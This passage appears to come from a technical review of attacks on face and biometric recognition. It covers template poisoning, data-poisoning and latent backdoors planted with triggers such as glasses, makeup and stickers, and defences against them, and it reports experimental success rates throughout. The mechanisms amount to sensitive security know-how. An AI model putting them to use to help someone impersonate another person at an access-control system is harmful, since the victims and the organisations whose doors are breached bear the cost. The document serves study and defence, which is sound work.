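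Lovisotto and colleagues tested three deep networks, FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, on photographs of 500 people from a public collection. They used 100 people to set the thresholds, split the other 400 equally into attackers and victims, and drew 1,000 random attacker-victim pairs. Each victim's template began with ten samples. The system added every sample it accepted, never discarded any, and used the same threshold for access and updates. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted more than half of the samples in which the attacker wore no glasses.

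The researchers tried three ways of comparing a sample with the template. Two compare it with the average of the stored samples or with the nearest one, as in the line example. The third uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the stored samples. The table shows the share of pairs in which the attack had succeeded after one, three and ten injection attempts, counting rejected attempts.

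| Network | Average of all samples | Nearest sample | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 1%, 9%, 77% | 40%, 93%, 95% | 6%, 35%, 81% |
| VGG16 | 4%, 19%, 85% | 61%, 98%, 100% | 9%, 42%, 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 2%, 20%, 97% | 38%, 95%, 96% | 9%, 54%, 87% |

In the first few attempts, the matching rule mattered much more than the network. With FaceNet, three attempts were enough in 93% of pairs under nearest-sample matching but in only 9% under averaging. Similarly, the line example needed one injection under nearest-sample matching and seven under averaging.

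Giving more weight to recent samples usually helped the attacker, as a shorter memory does in the example. With FaceNet, the attack's success rate after three attempts under averaging rose from 9% to 55%. Against the SVM, however, the success rate after ten attempts fell on all three networks, from 81% to 73% with FaceNet.

These results are weaker evidence about real cameras than the attacker's physical limits might suggest, because the researchers added the glasses digitally to existing photographs and their pipeline had no liveness check. They acknowledge that poisoning requires finer control than ordinary impersonation, because a sample has to reach a particular distance from the template, and a change in lighting or pose could prevent that. Tests on photographs also provide little evidence about Face ID, whose networks Apple trained with infrared and depth images.

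The thresholds were also lenient. The researchers set them at the equal error rate, between 0.9% and 3.0%, so the system would accept roughly one to three strangers in a hundred. The strictest FIDO level allows one in 10,000. A stricter threshold requires smaller steps, so the attack would presumably take longer or fail more often, but the researchers did not measure this.

### When the attacker does not know the network

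All the figures in the table assume that the attacker has a copy of the network. In a second test, the attacker designed the glasses with one network and used them against another. The success rate after ten attempts averaged about 15% and ranged from 5% to 30%, depending on the combination. Knowing the general design of the network helped little. The researchers trained a second FaceNet on different photographs, and glasses designed on one version worked against the other in only 9% to 27% of pairs.

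Most of these attacks failed at the start. In about 85% of pairs, the glasses never produced a sample that the other network accepted, while in only 2% the system accepted some samples but too few for the attack to succeed. The template can't start to change until the system accepts a first disguised sample, and getting an unfamiliar network to do that is an ordinary impersonation problem.

Even the 15% figure is probably too high for an attacker who meets the system for the first time. Lovisotto and colleagues always fitted the estimate of how strong a disguise has to be on the system under attack, where the attacker could try other people's faces without penalty for failing. This could be realistic for a phone that anyone can buy, but it is much less plausible for a door system inside a guarded building.

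### Why the victim may not notice

Because a locked-out victim may enrol again, Lovisotto and colleagues tracked three error rates for each pair as the injections accumulated:

- the impostor acceptance rate, the share of the attacker's samples without glasses that the system accepted as the victim
- the FNMR for the victim, calculated on samples outside the original template
- the FMR for other users, who were neither the attacker nor the victim

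The first rate rose quickly, averaging more than 90% after two injections under nearest-sample matching. The other two barely changed, apart from a small rise in the FMR with the SVM. The researchers suggest this rise occurred because the SVM's simple boundary had to take in extra space to cover the poisoned samples. They report that in the 2013 attack, the victim's FNMR had passed 40% after five injections and 90% after ten.

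In the line example, the average is at 0.51 or 0.61 when the attacker first gets in, so the victim at 0 is still within the accepted distance. What happens next depends on which samples the system keeps. If the attacker then logs in with a bare face while the victim stays away, a ten-sample window moves the average from 0.61 to 0.76 on the first login, 0.91 on the second and 1.06 on the third, at which point the system rejects the victim. If the system averages every sample, it takes 17 logins before the victim is rejected. If it matches against the nearest sample and discards nothing, the victim is never rejected, because their original samples are still there.

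A small template makes the lockout faster. With five enrolled samples and a five-sample window, the attacker gets in after three injections, and the next login with a bare face locks the victim out. This is close to the 2013 set-up, which Lovisotto and colleagues say produced different results from theirs because it started with five samples instead of ten and discarded old ones.

The attackers also had different goals. The early attacks continued until the victim's template had become the attacker's, while the 2020 attack stopped once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's samples.

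Other users are largely unaffected because they lie in other directions. When the average has moved 0.51 towards the attacker, someone whose face is also 1.5 from the victim's, but at a right angle to the attacker's, is √(1.5² + 0.51²) = 1.58 from it, slightly farther than before. Someone who closely resembles the attacker could benefit from the move, but one such person would hardly change an average over hundreds of users.

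Lovisotto and Eberz write in the notes published with their code that the victim can still use the system without being rejected after the attack. The experiments support this for ten injections with all samples weighted equally. They do not cover the following months, when the attacker's own logins would also enter the template. The published error curves also omit the version that favours recent samples. In the line example, if both people logged in equally often, the full average would settle near 0.75, where the system accepts both. An attacker who logged in much more often than the victim would eventually take over the template. The researchers left the longer-term effects of update rules to future work.

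Fingerprint templates can drift as well. Apple says Touch ID continues to expand its stored map of a finger with use. *LOPA* (2020) describes an attack on self-updating fingerprint systems that makes small linear changes to the recorded minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and submits the altered prints one after another. *Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports that the attack reduced authentication performance by 42.86%. That figure does not separate acceptance of the attacker from rejection of the victim, so it is unclear whether the victim would have noticed.

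### Detecting a template that moves in one direction

Each injection must move the template closer to the attacker, so successive updates tend to point the same way. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector that looks for this pattern. For each new sample, the system calculates the direction from the average of the victim's template to the sample, then takes the cosine similarity between that direction and the previous sample's direction. In the line example, every injection lies in the same direction, so the cosine is always 1. Two ordinary updates at (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.3) around an average of (0, 0) have a cosine of 0. If the cosine is too high, the system removes the suspicious samples from the template.

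Genuine changes can also point in one direction, as when a person grows a beard. The researchers therefore compared the injections with more than 1.1 million genuine updates, grouped by age, pose, facial hair, and glasses or sunglasses. The equal error rate, at which the share of poisoned updates missed equals the share of genuine updates flagged, was about 6% to 8% for most groups with FaceNet and ResNet-50, and about 14% for glasses. VGG16 did somewhat better, with 4% to 5% for most groups and 11% for glasses.

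Sunglasses caused the most trouble. They moved the embedding in a very consistent direction, perhaps because they were rarer in the training photographs and the networks had not learned to ignore them.

With the threshold set at the equal error rate for all groups together, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second injection attempt. The system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's bare-face samples at that point. The first two injections must be easier to detect than later ones, because an error rate of 5% to 8% would otherwise let more attacks through by the second attempt.

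The 6% figure is for a system that averages its samples. The researchers found that the detector worked about as well with the other matching rules, but it needs two updates to compare. Under nearest-sample matching, a single attempt succeeded in 38% to 61% of pairs. The detector could still remove the poisoned sample after the second injection, but in many cases the attacker would already have had an opportunity to get in.

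At the detector's overall false-alarm rate of 7.7% for FaceNet, a phone that updated its template 20 times a day would discard one or two genuine updates daily. That does little harm if the only consequence is a lost update. However, the detector is most likely to discard updates that reflect a lasting change, such as a new beard or new glasses, which self-update is meant to track.

A detector tuned on one network often, but not always, worked on another. With a threshold tuned on FaceNet, the error rates on ResNet-50 were almost the same as on FaceNet. With a threshold tuned on VGG16, one of the two error rates on ResNet-50 rose to 14% overall and 27% for glasses.

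An earlier defence, template sanitisation, checks how far the template has moved rather than the direction. *Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) proposed it, and *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) explains it in detail. The system compares the current average with the one from several updates ago. If the two are too far apart, it restores the old average and may alert an administrator. In an example with one attacker and one victim, this stopped the attack after four injections.

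The limit is hard to choose. In the line example, if each update counts for one tenth of the average, four injections move the template by 0.40. A user whose new beard put every sample at 0.9 would move it by 0.31 in four logins, so the limit would have to lie between 0.31 and 0.40. An attacker could also stay below the limit by taking shorter steps. Russu concedes this but argues that the attack would then need many more injections. Lovisotto and colleagues object that the earlier work never measured how many genuine updates the method would block.

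Another approach, which they attribute to Kloft and Laskov, is to watch for false rejections. The system sets aside some of the user's genuine samples and returns to an older template if the updated one starts to reject them. This would probably have caught the early attacks by the tenth injection, when victims' acceptance rates had fallen sharply. It would do little against the 2020 attack, which hardly changed the victim's FNMR. Most biometric systems also have no separate set of samples to test against.

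Lovisotto and colleagues did not test their detector against an attacker who knew about it. They also presented the injections one after another, while on a real device the victim would log in between them. Because the detector compares consecutive updates, a single genuine sample between two injections could hide their common direction. Comparing each update with a longer history might solve this, but it could also cause more false alarms when users grow beards or wear sunglasses.

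Five years later, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, still describes a conflict between updating templates for accuracy and keeping them secure. A simpler safeguard is to require a PIN or password before each update, as Windows Hello did when Lovisotto and colleagues wrote their paper. An attacker who doesn't know the PIN or password then cannot change the template, however good the disguise, but the user has to type it for every update.

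## Retraining a face classifier on a few poisoned photographs

Template poisoning changes one person's record. When an operator retrains a closed-set classifier, one batch of photographs can change how it treats everyone.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues (not the Chen group that developed FIBA) imagine a company that has replaced its badges with a face classifier. Someone who helps collect and label the training photographs adds a few pictures, or a few dozen, under the name of an employee who can enter most rooms. This insider does not know the network's design and has not seen the rest of the training data. After the next retraining, anyone who shows the trigger to the camera can pass as that employee.

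### How training ties a trigger to a name

A face classifier gives every known name a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*(name) = e^(score for that name) / (sum of e^(score) over all names)

For each training photograph, the loss is −ln *p*(label), where *p*(label) is the probability the network assigns to the name on file. The loss is close to 0 when this probability is close to 1, and grows as the probability falls. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss over all the photographs, both clean and poisoned.

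Suppose a company has three employees, Ana, Ben and their director, Clara, and each person's face adds 4 points to the score for their own name and nothing to the others. The classifier then gives a photograph of Ben a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + 2) = 96% for "Ben", and the loss is 0.04. The insider adds a photograph of Ben in distinctive glasses and labels it "Clara". The glasses do not affect the scores yet, so the probability of "Clara" is only 1.8% and the loss is 4.0, about a hundred times as large. Training adjusts the weights most for the pictures that the network gets wrong, so a few poisoned ones can have a large effect.

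Training can reduce this loss by linking either Ben's face or the glasses to Clara. Linking Ben's face to Clara would increase the loss on his genuine photographs, but linking the glasses to her would not increase the loss on the clean photographs, as long as nobody wears such glasses in them. If the insider adds pictures of several people in the glasses, the glasses are also the only feature that all the poisoned pictures share.

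Suppose that, after retraining, the glasses add 8 points to Clara's score. Ben gets 98% for "Clara" when he wears the glasses. A stranger whose face adds nothing to any score gets 99.9% for "Clara" when wearing them. Without the glasses, Ben still gets 96% for "Ben". Real networks do not separate faces from glasses this cleanly, and accuracy on ordinary faces can suffer if the network has trouble detecting the trigger.

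### One photograph or a pair of glasses

Chen, Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger. One was a single photograph of a person, which the attacker wants the network to recognise as somebody else. The other was a pattern that can appear in anybody's picture, such as a pair of glasses or an image laid faintly over the whole photograph.

They used frames from YouTube videos, about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and kept separate images for training, for making poisoned samples and for testing. They trained one network, DeepID, from scratch. The other, VGG-Face, had already been trained on 2.6 million clean images, and they retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. An attack counted as a success only if the network gave the target's name a probability above 85%.

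| Trigger | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 5 samples: 100% | 5 samples: 100% |
| Sunglasses, fully visible in the poisoned pictures | 57 samples: about 90% | 115 samples: 86%; 230 samples: 93% |
| Sunglasses, faint in the poisoned pictures | 57 samples: over 90% | 577 samples: 85%; 1,154 samples: 95% |

The result for a single photograph is less alarming than it looks. The researchers tested the network on the original picture and on copies with slight random noise, which a person could not tell apart. The result shows that a network can memorise a picture from five near-copies, but not that the person in it could pass as the target in front of a camera on another day.

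The glasses are the more useful trigger for an attacker because they work on faces the network has never seen. The figure of about 50 samples for a success rate above 90% comes from these tests, but it does not hold for every pattern. A large pair of black-framed glasses, drawn faintly in the poisoned pictures, succeeded only 7% of the time with 57 samples. The researchers suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more around the eyes. With 577 samples, every pair of glasses they tried on DeepID had a success rate above 90%.

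Starting from a clean network made the sunglasses attacks harder but did not stop them. It made an attack that laid one pattern over the whole image easier, and that attack needed only 11 poisoned samples on VGG-Face.

DeepID's accuracy on clean test photographs was 97.83% without poisoning. After poisoning, it ranged from 97.50% to 97.85% with the single-photograph trigger and from 97.50% to 98.00% with the glasses, so some poisoned networks did slightly better than the clean one.

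The 57 poisoned pictures are only about 0.01% of the 600,000 images, but the insider files them all under one name. The dataset averages about 470 images per person, so they would make up roughly a tenth of the target's file. A reviewer sampling the whole collection at random would probably miss them, but would see several other people when looking through the target's photographs.

### Real glasses on real faces

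In all of these tests, the researchers had added the glasses digitally. For a physical test, they photographed five people from five angles, once in real sunglasses and once in real reading glasses, which gave 50 pictures. They poisoned the training set with photographs of four of them in the glasses, plus digitally edited pictures, and tested whether the fifth person could pass as the target.

With the sunglasses, which were drawn faintly in the edited pictures, two of the five people succeeded in every test photograph after 40 poisoned samples. The other three still failed in at least one photograph after 200 samples. The reading glasses worked less well, but after 80 samples the network accepted each person from at least one angle. Each person had only five test photographs per object, so one picture changes that person's success rate by 20 percentage points. The experiment shows that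 ordinary glasses can activate such a backdoor, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how often.

### Seven everyday objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested real objects more thoroughly. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They then fine-tuned the last layers of three networks already trained to recognise other faces. They labelled every poisoned photograph with the target's name and repeated the attack with each volunteer as the target.

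The table gives accuracy on clean photographs, then attack success rate, at a 25% poison rate. Without a backdoor, the three networks were 99% to 100% accurate.

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 98%, 100% | 90%, 96% | 90%, 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100%, 100% | 99%, 94% | 100%, 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99%, 99% | 92%, 95% | 90%, 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99%, 99% | 93%, 95% | 90%, 99% |
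| White tape | 98%, 98% | 94%, 81% | 97%, 95% |
| Bandana | 100%, 98% | 94%, 98% | 100%, 99% |
| Earrings | 92%, 69% | 63%, 85% | 89%, 58% |

The sunglasses caused a negligible loss of accuracy, but the dots and tattoos lowered the accuracy of DenseNet and ResNet50 by between 7 and 10 percentage points. Wenger and colleagues describe the loss as negligible for the successful triggers, but an operator who knew that the network should score close to 100% might well investigate a drop that large.

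The poison rate is thousands of times higher than in the 2017 experiments, mainly because the dataset is so small. About 430 clean photographs were left for training, so a rate of 25% means roughly 140 poisoned ones, which is within the range that Chen, Liu and colleagues used. The target's file would have contained about 43 genuine photographs and 140 poisoned ones.

Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who controlled only some of the data. They added their volunteers to a set of 65 public figures, poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs and chose one of the public figures as the target. The attack still succeeded every time with sunglasses and 98% of the time with the bandana, but its success rate fell to 85% with the dots and 68% with the tape. In another test with up to 500 people, the success rates for the sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

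### Why earrings failed

The tattoos were about as small as the earrings and worked well, so size does not explain the difference. Wenger and colleagues suspected that position mattered, because a map of the areas that influenced the network's decisions showed that it relied on the middle of the face. They edited the pictures to move the earring there, and its success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses and the bandana to the neck, their success rates fell to 81% and 72%.

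This agrees with the later finding behind FIBA that face networks depend heavily on the eyes and nose. A network that has learned to ignore the edges of a picture barely responds to an earring, so it has to reduce the loss on the poisoned photographs in some other way. Wenger and colleagues found that it linked features of the faces themselves to the target's name, and then mistook people without earrings for the target. In the invented company, this would mean linking Ben's face to Clara. DenseNet's 85% success rate with earrings probably came partly from labelling too many people as the target, since the same network was only 63% accurate on clean photographs.

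Everyday objects have another drawback for an attacker, because other people own similar ones. The researchers photographed the volunteers with 26 other accessories, including hats, headbands, scarves and masks. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The 26 accessories activated the sunglasses backdoor about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it.

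Three of the volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs. When the researchers removed those three from the training data, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. The network had apparently learned from the clean pictures of people in glasses that glasses in general do not indicate the target. This may also explain why the wrong glasses never worked in the 2017 tests, where the dataset was much larger and presumably included many people with glasses. An operator could discover a broad backdoor by accident if the system identifies an employee in a new hat as the director.

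### Makeup as a trigger

In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) used a makeup style as the trigger, reasoning that makeup looks more natural on a face than a sticker or a coloured square. Software copied the style from reference photographs onto other people's faces, and the attacker relabelled those pictures with the target's name.

They tested three networks on two closed-set datasets, one with 62 people and 72 photographs of each, the other with 270 people and 500 photographs of each. At a poison rate of 10%, the attack succeeded an average of 96% of the time on the smaller set and 99.8% on the larger one. Average accuracy on clean photographs changed by less than half a percentage point on either set.

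The researchers applied all the makeup digitally, in both training and testing, so the results do not show that a person could apply the style by hand closely enough to activate the backdoor, or that the trigger would still work in different lighting. They also call the trigger hard to notice, but they support this only with example images and did not test it with human reviewers. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) has since proposed a way to detect such triggers.

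Anyone who opened the target's file would notice the attack, however natural the makeup looks, because most of the pictures labelled as the target would show other people. If poisoned pictures equal ten per cent of a set with 62 equally represented people, the file holds about six of them for every genuine picture of the target. With 270 people, it holds 27.

### What a reviewer could notice

All the attacks so far in this section use mislabelled pictures, in which one person's face appears under another person's name. Making the trigger faint does not hide the wrong label. Chen, Liu and colleagues stress how hard their faint glasses are to see, but someone who knows the director could notice that the photograph shows somebody else without seeing the glasses. A contractor who labels thousands of strangers is much less likely to notice.

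A computer can narrow the search for poisoned pictures. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They hid 100 mislabelled pictures among 50,000, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 pictures known to be clean, and used it to rank the whole set by loss. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them plainly mislabelled. A reviewer needs to find only one or two to know that somebody has tampered with the data.

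In a clean-label attack, every poisoned photograph shows the person named on its label. The obvious version adds pictures of Clara wearing the glasses, labelled "Clara". In the invented company, this does almost nothing. The classifier already gives the correct name a probability of 96% from Clara's face, so the loss is only 0.04 and training does little to link the glasses to her name. Turner and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. Even when they put the trigger on a quarter of the target category's pictures, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten categories.

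The researchers made the attack work by altering the pictures so that they were harder for the network to classify but still recognisable to a person. If the alterations removed all 4 points that Clara's face contributes, the three names would be equally likely and the loss would rise to 1.1. Training could then reduce the loss by linking the glasses to Clara. With 75 altered pictures, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half the categories. To check that the network was relying on the trigger, the researchers removed it from the poisoned training pictures, and the loss on those pictures stayed high.

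Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tried this with faces. They photographed ten volunteers with seven kinds of accessory and chose five pairs of attacker and target. Adding correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses failed completely for four of the pairs. For the fifth, the attack succeeded 35% of the time when these photographs made up 5% of the target's data, and 82% of the time when they made up 10%. Even before any poisoning, the network mistook this attacker in sunglasses for the target 26% of the time, possibly because the target wore similar eyeglasses in some pictures.

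The researchers then left the sunglasses out of the training pictures. They slightly changed the pixels of the target's own photographs so that training on them would have a similar effect to training on the attacker in sunglasses. The best method succeeded 85% to 100% of the time across the five pairs, and accuracy on clean photographs stayed above 99%. This attacker needs far more than the insider in the badge scenario does, including access to the training data and knowledge of the network's design.

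A reviewer of these photographs would find the right person under every name and nobody wearing the trigger, so the only visible clue would be the quality of the picture. Dao and colleagues report that stronger changes left clearly visible artefacts, while weaker ones lowered the success rate to between 0% and 98%, depending on the pair. In one test, a smoother alteration raised success from 52% to 98% while changing the picture less.

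Evidence on whether people notice poisoning comes mostly from images that don't show faces. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people tried to find the poisoned picture in groups of five pictures of cars and other objects. They did no better than chance, although the researchers had told them what triggers typically look like. Sun and colleagues argue that people are especially sensitive to changes in faces, so reviewers of staff photographs might do better.

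Clean-label attacks can also be weaker on faces. Sun and colleagues tested two established ones, which succeeded on average only 11% and 25% of the time on their smaller dataset. They attribute the failures to pictures of one person varying so much that a network may overlook a subtle trigger. *Narcissus* (2022) reports a clean-label attack that poisons 0.05% of the training data or less and also works with a physical trigger, but Dao and colleagues say the paper gives too little detail about the physical test to judge it.

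### Few modern systems retrain at enrolment

The badge scenario depends on retraining at enrolment, which open-set systems do not need. If the insider files a picture of Ben in glasses under Clara's name in such a system, Ben may be able to pass as Clara. But the extractor is not trained on that picture, so the glasses should not help anyone else, and deleting the picture ends the attack. An attacker would need access to the extractor's training data to make the glasses work for everybody.

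Le Roux and colleagues' objection to closed-set studies, which *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) also raises, therefore applies to every face experiment in this section. We can infer little about open-set systems from the figure of about 50 photographs. However, Le Roux and colleagues showed that poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor in an open-set extractor, and a later section covers the poison rates.

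The closed-set design still suits a small group that rarely changes, such as a household or a research team, because training a final layer on top of an existing network takes little data. The VGG-Face experiments used this arrangement and show that a clean, pre-trained network does not protect the layer trained on top of it from poisoning. Chen, Liu and colleagues also mention commercial services that let customers train their own face recognition models. None of these papers reports how many organisations control doors this way.

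Even an open-set system usually contains one closed-set classifier, the liveness check, which labels each picture "live" or "spoof". Le Roux and colleagues poisoned two such networks by adding triggers to pictures of printed photos and screens and changing their labels to "live". Tested on their own, the networks then accepted 99.9% to 100% of the fakes with a trigger, while their equal error rates on ordinary pictures changed by no more than about one percentage point. In a complete pipeline, one of the four triggers stopped working, probably because the alignment step damaged it. A reviewer who compared faces with names would not find this kind of poisoning, because the false label concerns liveness rather than identity.

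## Backdoored pre-trained models that fine-tuning completes

Someone who checks a company's staff photographs may find a poisoned one, but will find nothing if the photographs are all clean and the backdoor came with the network.

Most organisations download a trained face network and adapt it to their own people, because training one from scratch takes millions of labelled pictures. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) looked at 16,167 machine-learning projects active on GitHub in 2016 and found that about one in seven used at least one of five popular pre-trained image networks.

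Each layer of a network transforms the output of the layer before it. The early and middle layers produce features, a general description of the picture, and the last layer converts the features into scores for particular names. The customer replaces the last layer with one that has an output for each of its own people, then fine-tunes the network on its own photographs. It normally freezes most of the other layers, leaving their weights unchanged during training. Features that distinguish thousands of celebrities also distinguish employees, so the customer needs fewer photographs and less computation than it would to train a network from scratch.

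An ordinary backdoor ties a trigger to one of the supplier's output labels, so replacing the last layer incidentally destroys it. *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduces a backdoor that avoids this problem. A latent backdoor ties the trigger to the features of a person for whom the supplied network has no output, and it becomes usable when a customer adds that person.

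### Tying a trigger to someone the network does not know

In their conference slides, Yao and colleagues imagine a doctoral student whose department plans to install face recognition. She wants her adviser's access so that she can approve her own thesis. The department's system doesn't exist yet, but she can tamper with the network on which the department will build it. An earlier version of the paper, *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), sets out five steps:

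1. The attacker temporarily retrains a clean network to recognise the target, using pictures of the target and of other people.
2. A computer searches for a trigger that makes other people's pictures produce features similar to the target's at a chosen inner layer.
3. The attacker adjusts the weights to bring those features still closer together, while training the network to classify ordinary pictures correctly.
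4. The attacker puts the original last layer back, which removes the target's name from the outputs.
5. The attacker publishes the network and advises customers to freeze the layers that contain the backdoor.

Suppose the frozen layers at the invented company from the previous section describe each face with three numbers. Ana's face gives (4, 0, 0), Ben's gives (0, 4, 0) and Clara's gives (0, 0, 4). The company trains a last layer that uses these numbers as the scores for the three names, so it assigns a photograph of Ben a 96% probability of being Ben. If the network has a latent backdoor, Ben's face with the trigger gives (0, 0, 4), and the same last layer assigns the photograph a 96% probability of being Clara.

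The company's photographs contain no trigger and no wrong names. The last layer has only learned to recognise Clara, and the better it does this, the more reliably the trigger works.

### Faces and irises

For the face experiment, Yao and colleagues started from VGG-Face, a 16-layer network that recognises about 2,600 people. The simulated customer adapted it to recognise 65 other public figures by fine-tuning the last two layers on about 6,000 photographs. The attacker had 45 photographs of the target, none of them in the customer's set. In the iris experiment, the customer adapted the same network to recognise 520 people by their irises, and the attacker had three pictures of the target's irises.

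In two further tests, the attacker's pictures of the target came from a different source than the customer's. In one, the customer used frames from YouTube videos of 13 members of Congress, while the attacker used low-resolution portraits found through Google. In the other, eight volunteers photographed their own irises with phones, and the attacker cropped the target's irises out of five portraits from the web.

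| Test | Accuracy from a clean network | Accuracy from an infected network | Attack success, several target pictures | Attack success, one target picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 public figures | 97.4% | 91.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| 520 irises | 90.4% | 90.8% | 100% | 78.6% |
| 13 politicians | not reported | 97.1% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| 8 volunteers' irises | not reported | 96.2% | 90.8% | 77.1% |

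The accuracy figures for infected networks come from the attacks with several target pictures.

In the first face test, the infected network's error rate was 8.2%, compared with 2.6% for the clean one, although Yao and colleagues call their accuracy comparable. A customer might still miss the difference, because 91.8% accuracy looks reasonable to someone who has not adapted a clean copy for comparison. In the large iris test, the infected network was no less accurate than the clean one.

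An attacker who cannot predict which person will matter can target several people. In the politician test, the success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets and fell to 60% with nine.

The researchers inserted all the triggers into image files, so these results do not show that a trigger would work if a person wore it in front of a camera. Detection and alignment could also damage a trigger, as they did to one of Le Roux and colleagues' triggers for the liveness check.

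All four of Yao and colleagues' tests used closed-set classifiers. In principle, enrolment in an open-set system could complete the backdoor without fine-tuning. Once Clara enrols, her template holds her ordinary features, and a stranger with the trigger would produce similar ones. The attack may be harder there, because a matcher requires the similarity to pass a fixed threshold, while their face classifier only had to score the target above 64 other people.

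### Why a test of the supplied network finds nothing

A careful customer might test the downloaded network on the celebrities it was trained to recognise. It would recognise them about as well as a clean network does, and it could not label any test picture "Clara" because it has no output for that name.

Detectors that examine the outputs have the same problem. For each output, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest pattern that would make the model assign every picture to that output. If one output needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the detector flags it as the likely target of a backdoor. It cannot test for a backdoor targeting Clara until the customer has added her. When Yao and colleagues ran it on the customer's finished classifier, it produced a pattern that differed significantly from the real trigger. They suspect it failed because it searches across the whole model, from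 picture to name, while their attack acts on an inner layer.

A latent backdoor's trigger makes different people's features nearly identical, and a tester could look for this in the supplied network without any names. Yao and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no test of that network can detect a latent backdoor. Researchers have since built detectors that search for such patterns, with mixed results.

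### Freezing more or fewer layers

Whether the latent backdoor survives depends on which layers the customer freezes. Yao and colleagues placed one in the 14th of VGG-Face's 16 layers and varied the number of layers the customer froze. The attack succeeded every time with 14 or 15 layers frozen, but its success rate fell to 0% as soon as fine-tuning changed the layers that carried the backdoor. Training on clean photographs did nothing to keep the trigger's features close to the target's, so the match disappeared as the weights changed.

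Training every layer is a possible defence, but the classifier became less accurate as the customer trained more layers on the same number of photographs. A network with millions of adjustable weights can memorise a small training set instead of learning features that work on new pictures. Most customers download a network because they have too little data to train every layer well.

A customer could instead train only the layers where an attacker is likely to have hidden a backdoor. Yao and colleagues suggest that customers attack their own copy of the model to find the earliest layer at which a latent backdoor works. For VGG-Face this was the 14th layer, but the researchers think an attacker with more data and computing power could use an earlier one. Customers can't rely on the supplier's advice about which layers to train, because a dishonest supplier will recommend freezing the ones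 that carry the backdoor. This recommendation would not look suspicious, because tutorials from Google and Facebook also told customers to train only the last layer.

### Fine-tuning the whole network on clean data

The fall to 0% applies to one kind of attack. A year earlier, Ji and colleagues had tampered with VGG-Face in a way that survived fine-tuning of every layer. They adapted the network to 500 new people, using 20,000 training photographs. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time, and accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points below a clean system's 90.2%.

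However, the attack by Ji and colleagues only makes the network mistake one photograph, and slightly altered copies of it, for the target. The single-photograph trigger in the 2017 poisoning experiments had the same limit. The attack may survive fine-tuning because an error on so few pictures has little effect on ordinary training. Ji and colleagues edited a small part of the network's weights directly, a method that a later section covers.

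*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor aimed at customers who fine-tune every layer. The attacker simulates several customers' fine-tuning and looks for a trigger that still works after every simulated run. The attacker then trains the network on the ordinary task and the backdoor together, so that both depend on the same features. Finally, the attacker trains the network to ignore the trigger. The customer's clean fine-tuning reverses this last step.

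In a test on satellite pictures of 45 kinds of landscape, the trigger worked on 0.01% of pictures before the customer fine-tuned the network and 87% afterwards. The fine-tuned network was 93% accurate. In the same test, the trigger for Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor worked on only 2% of pictures.

Jin and colleagues also tried to clean the fine-tuned network by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures. This cut the attack's success rate to 20%, but accuracy fell to 62%. Further fine-tuning on clean pictures restored accuracy to 92% but also raised the attack's success rate to 48%. An operator who measured the attack's success rate only after removing the neurons would have overestimated how well the clean-up worked.

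The attacker has to predict the customer's task quite closely. A backdoor prepared with photographs of house numbers succeeded only 0.04% of the time after the customer fine-tuned on handwritten digits. Jin and colleagues did not test faces, where the attacker would at least need pictures of the right target.

Clean fine-tuning still works against some other backdoors. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted speech-model backdoors that one person's natural voice triggered, and found that clean fine-tuning removed them.

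Instead of fine-tuning the supplied network, a customer can train a new one to imitate its outputs on clean pictures, a method called distillation. The new network is never trained on the trigger, so it should not learn to respond to it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, confirmed this for four established attacks on everyday photographs. The attacks' success rates were between 96% and 100% in the original networks and below 1% in the copies.

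Lee and colleagues then built a backdoor with a trigger made of patterns that already occur in many clean pictures. Distilled copies of the network learned the hidden rule from the clean pictures, and the attack succeeded against them 95% to 99% of the time. It failed completely when the customer used a smaller set of pictures with none from the target category. The experiments did not include faces, but a trigger that resembles a common facial feature might survive distillation for the same reason.

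### Self-supervised face encoders

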